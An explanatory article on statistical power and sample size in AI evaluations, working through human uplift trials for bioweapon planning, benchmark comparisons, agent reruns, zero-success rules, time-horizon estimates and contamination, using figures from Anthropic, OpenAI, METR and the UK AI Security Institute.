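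For scores, U also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose AI raises the average mark for a written plan from 25 to 50, so U is 2. If graders then remove 15 marks that every participant earns for trivial steps, the averages become 10 and 35 and U rises to 3.5, even though the plans and d haven't changed. Vaccaro and colleagues say an advantage of U is that it has no units and allows comparisons between different tasks, but this works only if zero means the same thing on each scale. A threshold for U therefore applies only to the task and rubric it was set for.

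### Anthropic's threshold of 2.8

Few developers have tested a model against a published uplift threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The institute, citing Anthropic's report, puts the groups at 8 to 10 people, though Vaccaro and colleagues list the sample size as not provided.

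With ten people per group, a two-sided 5% test has 80% power only for effects of about d = 1.3 or more. An AI system could plausibly change the quality of a written plan by that much, so a trial this small could still detect it. Comparing the result with the threshold is harder than detecting an effect.

According to *Claude 4*, an online primer, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk in this trial was an uplift of 2.8. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the control group scored 25%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. That gave an uplift of 2.53, just under the limit.

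The precision of this ratio depends on what the margins represent. If they are standard deviations of individual scores, with ten people per group the 95% interval for U runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% limits for each average, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial's results don't establish whether the true uplift was acceptable by Anthropic's own standard.

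The next table gives the implied curves for a trial like this one, assuming a 25% average in the control group and equal variation in both groups. A company could clear a model whenever the estimate is below 2.8, or only when the upper bound is also below 2.8 (rule C).

| True uplift | Estimate below 2.8 (margins are standard deviations) | Upper bound below 2.8 (same) | Estimate below 2.8 (margins are 95% limits) | Upper bound below 2.8 (same) |
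|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |
| 1.5 | over 99% | 93% | 97% | 62% |
| 2 | 97% | 57% | 87% | 30% |
| 2.5 | 74% | 16% | 65% | 11% |
| 2.8 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 3.5 | 10% | under 1% | 21% | under 1% |

(The normal approximation flatters a trial this small, so the true figures would be somewhat less favourable.)

If Anthropic had gone by the estimate alone, it would have had a 10% to 21% chance of clearing a model with a true uplift of 3.5. Instead, it released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The company was also weighing general improvements in the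 model's knowledge and capabilities, but its reasoning was close to rule C, which was the right approach for a result this imprecise.

A moderately larger trial could have made the threshold more useful and would have been worth paying for, but no realistic trial could distinguish a true uplift of 2.5 from one of 2.8. For a 95% chance of clearing a model whose true uplift is 2, Anthropic would have needed about 33 people per group if the margins are standard deviations, or about 85 if they are 95% limits. For a true uplift of 2.5, it would have needed about 265 or 690, respectively.

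Anthropic could also have improved the estimate without recruiting anyone else, by assigning more of the participants to the control group. About 86% of the variance of the estimated ratio, on a log scale, comes from the control group, because an error of a few points is a larger fraction of the controls' average of 25 than of the model group's 63. Fourteen controls and six people with the model would have given about the same precision as 24 people split equally.

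Other results from Anthropic illustrate how unstable such ratios are. Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists two bioweapons planning trials of Claude Sonnet 3.7, one with a significant uplift of 2.1 and the other with a nonsignificant uplift of 1.5. The trials may have differed in their participants or rubrics, but with groups of ten, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

### OpenAI's 2024 study and the cost of ten tests

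Developers also have to decide how to treat several outcomes at once. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published in January 2024, tested 100 people on research tasks relevant to making biological threats. Vaccaro and colleagues summarise it as having 25 people per condition and five outcomes: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time and difficulty. The uplift was 1.15 and not significant.

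The following month Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the study "deeply worrisome" in a published reply and objected to its correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers make such corrections because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides alpha by the number of tests.

Four groups of 25 people allow two comparisons between people with and without the model, and measuring five outcomes in each comparison gives ten tests. A Bonferroni correction lowers alpha from 5% to 0.5%, which reduces the power to detect a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) on any one outcome from 42% to 15%. The trial would miss an effect of that size on accuracy about 85% of the time, so a non-significant result from this design is very weak evidence that a model is safe.

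But without the correction, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result even if AI had no effect on anything. The real chance would be lower, because outcomes measured on the same people tend to be correlated. Vaccaro and colleagues want safety trials to use lenient corrections and report both raw and corrected p-values. Reporting both at least lets readers apply their own standard.

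A better solution is to design the study to need fewer tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to name a single primary outcome in advance, or a combined score with fixed weights. If a study like OpenAI's had one primary outcome and analysed both comparisons together, the same number of participants would give it 50 people per group and 70% power at d = 0.5, with no correction for multiple tests.

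### What practitioners report

Most human uplift trials are larger than Anthropic's but much smaller than either proposal requires. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants and ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. Only three had more than 1,000.

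A trial with 110 people split into two equal groups has 80% power to detect an effect of about d = 0.53. If the true effect is d = 0.3, the power is 35% at an alpha of 5% and 11% at an alpha of 0.5%. A typical team would have to recruit more than five times as many people to detect this smaller effect with 80% power under the stricter guidelines.

Paskov and colleagues sort the practitioners' problems by the kind of validity they threaten. They leave out statistical validity because, they explain, practitioners talked about defining, identifying and generalising effects, not estimating them. Given the sample sizes, this may reflect what worried the practitioners more than where the studies were weak. But several of the problems they did raise also change the power curve.

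Differences in participants' skill with AI can shrink the average effect and increase the sample size a trial needs. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for a novice who had never used AI tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Suppose half the participants know how to use the model and improve by d = 0.6, while the other half don't improve. The average effect is then 0.3, and the trial needs 175 people per group, compared with 44 if everyone were skilled.

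Testing whether the effect depends on skill can require even more participants. In a trial with equal numbers of skilled and unskilled people, the difference between their two effects has a standard error twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference of a given size therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, as the guidelines also state. Detecting a difference of d = 0.3 with an alpha of 0.5% and 80% power takes about 1,184 people per group. Teams that can't recruit that many should say in advance that they will treat any comparison of subgroups as exploratory.

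Practitioners also expected people in control groups to cheat by using AI, since the tools are easy to get. If a fifth of the control group gain the full benefit of AI, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth and the required sample rises from 175 to about 273 per group. Suggested remedies included restricted laptops, blocked websites and an amnesty after the study in which participants could admit to using AI. The amnesty helps to measure how much cheating occurred, but excluding everyone who confesses would undo part of the randomisation.

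Some teams recruit a more uniform group of participants to reduce variation or dropout. Cutting the standard deviation from 20 points to 15 reduces the required sample by 44%. But the result then applies to a narrower group, which matters a great deal in misuse trials, where researchers can't recruit the people they are worried about and have to use students or professionals instead.

### Getting more power from the same people

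Since most teams can't recruit their way to 300 per group, they have to get more information from each participant.

The cheapest way to increase power is to give participants a pre-test of the task before randomisation and use their scores as a covariate in the analysis, as the guidelines recommend. As with the earlier exam in the course study, this reduces the required sample size by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation with the final score, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 175 people per group to about 131. Pre-tests help less when the task is so hard that nearly every novice scores zero.

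Non-numerical information can also improve precision. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reanalysed a trial of whether free access to scientific papers raises their citation counts. They showed an LLM pairs of abstracts, asked which paper would get more citations, and used the number of times it chose each paper as a covariate. In one setting, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. The estimated effect stays unbiased even when the LLM's predictions are poor, because the adjustment for each paper doesn't use that paper's own group assignment. Uplift researchers could try this with participants' application essays, but a 50% gain isn't a safe planning assumption until they have seen how well the essays predict performance.

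A graded outcome can save far more. Turning a score into pass or fail throws away information, especially when few people pass. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and AI raises them by d = 0.3. For 80% power at an alpha of 5%, the trial needs:

| Outcome | People per group |
|---|---|
| The score itself | 175 |
| A pass mark that 50% of controls reach | 275 |
| A pass mark that 20% of controls reach | 327 |
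| A pass mark that 5% of controls reach | 654 |

Anthropic used graded outcomes in a later virology trial. *Section 2*, an online summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. The average scores it reports ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for the best-performing setup. Several practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also favoured scoring the steps within a task.

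A graded score can rise even when people can't accomplish anything more. AI can make a written plan more fluent, for example, and graders may reward that. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, people with LLMs were ahead at nearly every intermediate step but were no more likely to finish. Counting the failures that would stop the whole procedure is a good compromise, because the score is still graded but stays close to whether people can complete the procedure.

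#### Several tasks per person

METR's 2025 trial of experienced open-source developers randomised tasks instead of people, so each developer worked with AI on some tasks and without it on others. Comparing developers with themselves removes differences in skill between developers from the comparison. Paskov and colleagues cite the trial as a case where AI access didn't improve performance.

Suppose half the variance in task scores comes from differences between people and the true effect is d = 0.3. A trial that randomises people and gives each person one task needs 350 people in total for 80% power. Giving each person ten tasks reduces this to 192. If each person instead does five tasks with AI and five without, in random order, 18 people are enough by the general formula.

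The last figure, 18 people, is too low to rely on because it assumes that AI helps everyone equally. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.3, the trial needs about 26 people, and an exact calculation for a sample this small would add slightly more. A sample of 18 or 26 people is also a weak basis for conclusions about all developers.

The design fails if working with AI on one task changes how someone does the next. An experienced programmer may carry over little from an afternoon with an AI tool, but a novice who has learned a laboratory technique from a model will still know it when working without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues list a cybersecurity trial by Meta in which the same 62 volunteers took part in each stage. If everyone in a trial like that gets AI in the later stage, researchers also can't separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of practice.

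#### Pooling trials

Teams can also combine results. Ten trials with 110 people each would together have 80% power to detect d = 0.17 if the effect were the same in all of them. If the true effect varied between trials with a standard deviation of 0.2, the smallest effect they could detect with that power would rise to about d = 0.24, and the pooled estimate would be an average over different tasks and models. Variation on that scale is likely. One of the practitioners pointed out that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with LLMs, and providers sometimes change a model during a study without announcing it.

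Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from a model's benchmark scores and running a human trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a threshold. This could save a lot of money, but someone has to fit the predictive model first. The nine published ratios in their table come from several tasks, and most have wide margins of error. Pooling and prediction will both work better if teams reuse the same tasks, keep the control condition identical, and publish each group's average, standard deviation and size.

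## Power in benchmark and agent evaluations

When researchers test an AI model directly, rather than the people who use it, they sample benchmark questions instead of participants. Results also vary because a language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. An agent, which is a model that works through a long task with tools, may succeed on one run and fail on the next because of an early choice. Researchers can add more questions, more answers to each question or more runs of each task, and each of these reduces a different part of the noise.

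### Miller's formula

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts the usual sample size formula to two models, A and B, that answer the same questions. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of questions, δ is the true gap in average score between the two models, and K is the number of times each model answers each question. σ² is the average variance of a model's repeated answers to the same question. ω² is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the two models' true success rates, and it is small when the same questions are hard for both models.

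If the benchmark already exists, the planner can turn the formula round to get the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n]

In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions whose difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Answering each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls this a measured reduction, but Miller calculated it from assumed inputs. Miller also mistakenly sets ω² at 1/9. His assumed correlation of 0.5 between the models gives 1/12, so the minimum detectable effects should be about 12.9 and 6.8 points.

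Miller also suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, because his formula gives 969 for detecting a 3-point gap between two models. That calculation assumes that a model's score on a given question doesn't vary between runs, which is possible only when researchers can read the model's probability for each answer directly. If each model gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, and the other inputs stay the same, detecting the same gap takes about 3,900 questions.

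### A curve for 200 questions

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model is better than its old one. Both score near 70% on a benchmark of 200 questions, and each answers every question once. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is 3.2 points. If the company instead tests the models on separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error is 4.6 points. The table gives the probability of a significant result in favour of the better model.

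| True gap | 200 questions, same for both | 200 each, different | 1,000 questions, same for both | 1,000 each, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9% | 6% | 28% | 16% |
| 5 points | 34% | 19% | 93% | 68% |
| 10 points | 87% | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 200 shared questions, the minimum detectable effect is about 9 points. A company that releases a new version every few months may care about gains of 2 or 3 points, which a test of this size would usually fail to detect. Detecting a 2-point gain with 80% power would require about 4,100 questions.

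Pairing helps because questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. With a correlation of 0.5, the two models disagree on about 42 of the 200 questions. If the gap is 5 points, the better model alone is right on about 26 of those and the other model alone on 16. That is a lead of 10, but a significant result requires a lead of about 13. If the scores were uncorrelated, the models would disagree on 84 questions, and the same lead would be harder to distinguish from chance.

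Two versions of one model may agree even more often. At a correlation of 0.8 between their question scores, 200 questions give the same power as 500 at 0.5. But a researcher can use the pairing only if she has both models' results for each question, and developers often publish only the overall score.

### More answers or more questions

Having the models answer each question several times is easy, but it removes only the noise from their inconsistency. Suppose that inconsistency accounts for a third of the variance in each model's scores. If both models answer the 200 questions five times, power at a 5-point gap rises from 34% to 62%. More repeats can't raise it above about 76%, because the company would still have only 200 questions. With the same 1,000 answers per model spread over 1,000 different questions, power would be 93%.

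New questions can cost far more than more answers to existing ones, however. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a benchmark of 510 legal contracts whose labelling cost an estimated $2 million, or about $4,000 per contract. An evaluator facing such costs would do better to collect repeated answers first.

All these figures treat the questions as a sample from a larger population of questions, as Miller does. If the company cares only about these 200, perhaps because they are the actual requests its product must handle, inconsistency is the only source of noise. Power at a 5-point gap is then 47% with one answer per question and 99% with five. Most people who quote a benchmark score want to conclude something about mathematics or programming in general, so they need the earlier, lower figures.

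Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, can make its answers more consistent. Miller advises against this unless the researcher wants to study the model at the lower temperature. In one of his examples, a model whose chance of answering correctly ranges from 0% to 100% across questions becomes always right or always wrong on each one. This removes the inconsistency but triples the variance between questions.

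### Questions that share a source

Some benchmarks ask several questions about each passage of text, or translate each question into several languages. These related questions add less information than independent ones would. Miller found that allowing for this in results from Anthropic's models made the standard error 1.10 times as large on one reading benchmark, 1.88 times as large on a set of translated maths problems and 3.05 times as large on DROP, another reading benchmark. DROP's 9,622 questions about 588 passages therefore gave about as much information as 1,030 independent questions.

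Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a planner can predict this loss before running an evaluation. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, generates school maths problems from templates by changing details such as the numbers. A small maths model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. If two such models answered separate random sets, the minimum detectable effect would be about 11 points with 100 templates and about 36 with ten. Testing the models on the same set would lower both figures.

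The usual design effect, calculated from a small pilot, underestimated the increase in standard deviation by 13% to 21%. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the evaluation used a large share of those available. After Qiu corrected for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49, close to the measured 3.52. With 20 templates, going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

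The penalty was smaller for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave as much precision as about 26 tasks chosen at random. The pilot required no new runs, because other teams had already published their results for each task, and the results of three earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new one. Qiu cautions that the correlation within sources varies between models, so the planner should estimate it again once she has her own results.

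### Small test sets

Well before today's chatbots existed, researchers were reporting gains too small for their benchmarks to detect reliably. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. For each test, they compared the average gain in papers that claimed a new record with the smallest gain over the existing record that the test had 80% power to detect.

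| Test | Examples | Minimum detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 points | 0.4 points |

If the true gains were as large as the claimed ones, power would be roughly 15% on WNLI, 19% on MRPC and 35% on SST-2. The larger test sets had plenty of power. Card and colleagues expected power on the small test sets to fall further, because gains tend to shrink as scores approach 100%. They also recommended calculating power for a range of possible gains.

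Many newer benchmarks are small because their difficult, specialised tasks are expensive to write. Small samples make the standard 95% interval less reliable, because it relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is close to normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 questions, this interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width, as though the result were certain.

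They recommend replacing the standard interval for a single model's score with either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a line or two of code. Their simulation slightly favors the Bayesian method, because they generated the true accuracies from the same distribution the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did no worse than the standard interval.

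Their average combines very different results for easy and moderately hard benchmarks. An exact calculation for 100 questions shows that the standard interval contains the true accuracy 95% of the time if that accuracy is 70%, but only 88% of the time if it is 95%. The normal formula is therefore reasonable for the company's 200-question example. If the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a test, the planner should use an exact calculation or a simulation, as she would for a trial with few successes.

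### Agents with ten runs

Running an agent can take hours and cost a lot, so researchers often run each task only once. Jarmak describes a comparison of two agent configurations on five programming tasks, in which one led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the lead came from a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead had shrunk to 0.0035 and the advantage on that task had disappeared.

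Scores on larger benchmarks are steadier but still vary between runs. Jarmak reports that Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that scores based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at a temperature of zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, comparing two agents that each run the benchmark once has a minimum detectable effect of about 6 points, even if the conclusion is limited to those tasks. With five runs each, the minimum detectable effect falls to about 2.7 points.

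The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had finished it in 6 of 10.

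This apparent doubling isn't statistically significant (p = 0.37 on Fisher's exact test). If the true rates were 30% and 60%, a two-sided z-test on ten runs each would have about 29% power, and Fisher's exact test would have about 12%. AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version to reach 80% power with the z-test, or 49 with the exact test. With ten runs each and a true rate of 30% for the older version, the exact test reaches 80% power only if the newer version succeeds about 95% of the time.

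Other evidence also suggests that the newer version was stronger. In 3 of 10 attempts, it finished a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than an early version, which it places very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By itself, the ten-run comparison is weak evidence in either direction.

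AISI also counts the steps completed on each run, which uses more of the data. In the April version of the test, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If each model's runs had a standard deviation of 6 steps, a t-test on ten runs per model would have about 56% power to detect a true gap of 6 steps. As with other graded scores, though, two models can differ by several steps even when neither can finish the attack.

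More runs of "The Last Ones" would also measure performance on only that one network. For a claim about cyberattacks in general, ten runs on one network are like ten answers to the same benchmark question.

### What zero successes rule out

Safety evaluators often hope that a model will fail every time. If its true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in k runs is:

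1 − (1 − p)^k

This is a power curve for the rule "report the capability if any run succeeds".

| True success rate | 10 runs | 30 runs | 59 runs | 299 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, ten runs have only a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and 95% power takes 59 runs. Ten failures in a row rule out success rates above about 26% at the 95% level, as in the trial where none of ten controls succeeded, but they don't show that the model can't do the task. As a rule of thumb, k failures in a row rule out rates above roughly 3/k.

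Whether a success rate of 5% or 1% matters depends on how many tries a malicious user gets. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and the user can run it 100 times without being caught, the chance of at least one success is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). An evaluator worried about automated attacks would need to rule out very low rates, and the number of runs required grows quickly as the rate falls. If failed attempts are expensive or set off alarms, ruling out a rate of 20% or 30% may be enough.

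The rule also doesn't measure how often the model succeeds. One success in ten runs shows that the model can do the task, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 0.3% to 45%.

### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

Researchers also summarise agents by their time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability. They measure a task's length by how long human experts take to complete it. To estimate the time horizon, they run the agent on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. METR does this for software engineering and AISI for cybersecurity. The method needs tasks long enough for the agent to fail some of them.

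Only six of AISI's cybersecurity tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. So AISI's estimates of both models' 80% horizons have very high upper bounds.

Six tasks provide little information, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The table gives the success rate on ten-hour tasks and the chance of solving all six for models with 80% horizons of 8, 16 and 32 hours.

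| True 80% horizon | Success rate on a ten-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 76% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 86% | 42% |
| 32 hours | 93% | 64% |

A perfect score is quite possible for all three models. Rerunning the tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which six tasks AISI happened to have. Telling a model with an 8-hour horizon from one with a 16-hour horizon with 80% power would take about 113 ten-hour tasks, under the same assumptions and with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results. If each task took 32 hours, 67 would be enough, because the models would fail more of them.

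The same limit applies to METR's software horizons once models can do most of METR's longest tasks. It matters because horizons double quickly. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time for its cybersecurity tasks at 4.7 months, so a test that can't distinguish an 8-hour horizon from a 16-hour one can't distinguish models nearly five months apart on that trend.

The overall trend is easier to measure than any one model's horizon, because it uses results from many models. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's results. But every model in AISI's data attempted the same tasks. If the six long tasks are unusually easy for AI, the horizons of all the strongest models will be too high, and leaving out one model at a time won't reveal the error.

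### A published curve over true effects

Power curves are still rare in AI evaluations, but *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) includes one. Georgantas built AIPR, which uses a language model to score scientific manuscripts, and tested whether its scores separate papers that a machine learning conference accepted from those it rejected. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

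Before collecting any data, Georgantas simulated the study at a range of true AUROCs and plotted the power for 100 and 300 papers. With 100 papers, power reached 80% at an AUROC of about 0.67. This showed in advance that a null result would be good evidence against a strong score but not against a weak one. AIPR went on to reach an AUROC of 0.87 on 100 papers, and a cheaper version reached 0.82 on 300.

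The study had much less power for its other main comparison. Georgantas gave the same model a one-paragraph request for a score instead of AIPR's long instructions, and it reached 0.80. The 0.07 gap between the two prompts was not significant (95% interval −0.01 to 0.16). He calculated afterwards that the study had 80% power only for a true gap of at least 0.10, and he sensibly does not claim that AIPR is better or that the two are equivalent.

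The minimum detectable gap may be nearer 0.12 than 0.10, because the width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.043. At that precision, detecting a true gap of 0.05 would take nearly 600 papers. Georgantas had also planned the second comparison in advance, so he could have drawn its power curve before choosing to grade 100 papers with the more expensive model. That curve would have been more useful than the first to anyone deciding whether to pay for AIPR.

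### Errors that more questions can't fix

These power calculations account only for sampling error, the noise that comes from testing a limited number of questions, answers and runs. A score can also be wrong because the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance or because the model was trained on the questions. Larger samples don't fix either problem, and they can make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

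AISI restricted elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do, in its time horizon tests. It limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and gave them only simple tools so that it could compare them with earlier models. AISI acknowledges that the results therefore understate what the models can do. GPT-5.5 reliably completed all but one of the long tasks under the token limit, and it solved that one on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. On the simulated network attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

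The zero-success curve therefore applies only to the evaluators' setup. If a model fails all 59 attempts with a small budget and poor tools, the evaluators have good evidence that its success rate is below 5% under those conditions. A user with better tools or a larger budget could get much better results. Evaluators can partly address this by repeating the test at several budgets, as AISI does, and by treating a score that is still rising at the largest budget as a lower limit on the model's ability.

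Contamination, where a model's training data included the benchmark's questions or answers, usually raises scores. Suppose two models would each score 70% on new questions, but one has memorised the answers to a tenth of the benchmark and so scores 73% on it. With 200 questions and the same correlation as before, the company has a 15% chance of finding the memorising model significantly better, and with 5,000 questions the chance is over 99%.

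Georgantas shows two ways to check for this. He used papers whose acceptance decisions came out after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised the decisions. The model might still have seen some of the papers, so he repeated the analysis without the 70 that had appeared online before that date. The AUROC was 0.83 on the remaining 230, compared with 0.82 on all 300. A benchmark developer can do something similar by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets. The power of that comparison depends on how much memorised answers raise the model's score. If the model scores near 70%, comparing 200 old questions with 200 new ones has only about a 10% chance of detecting a 3-point advantage.
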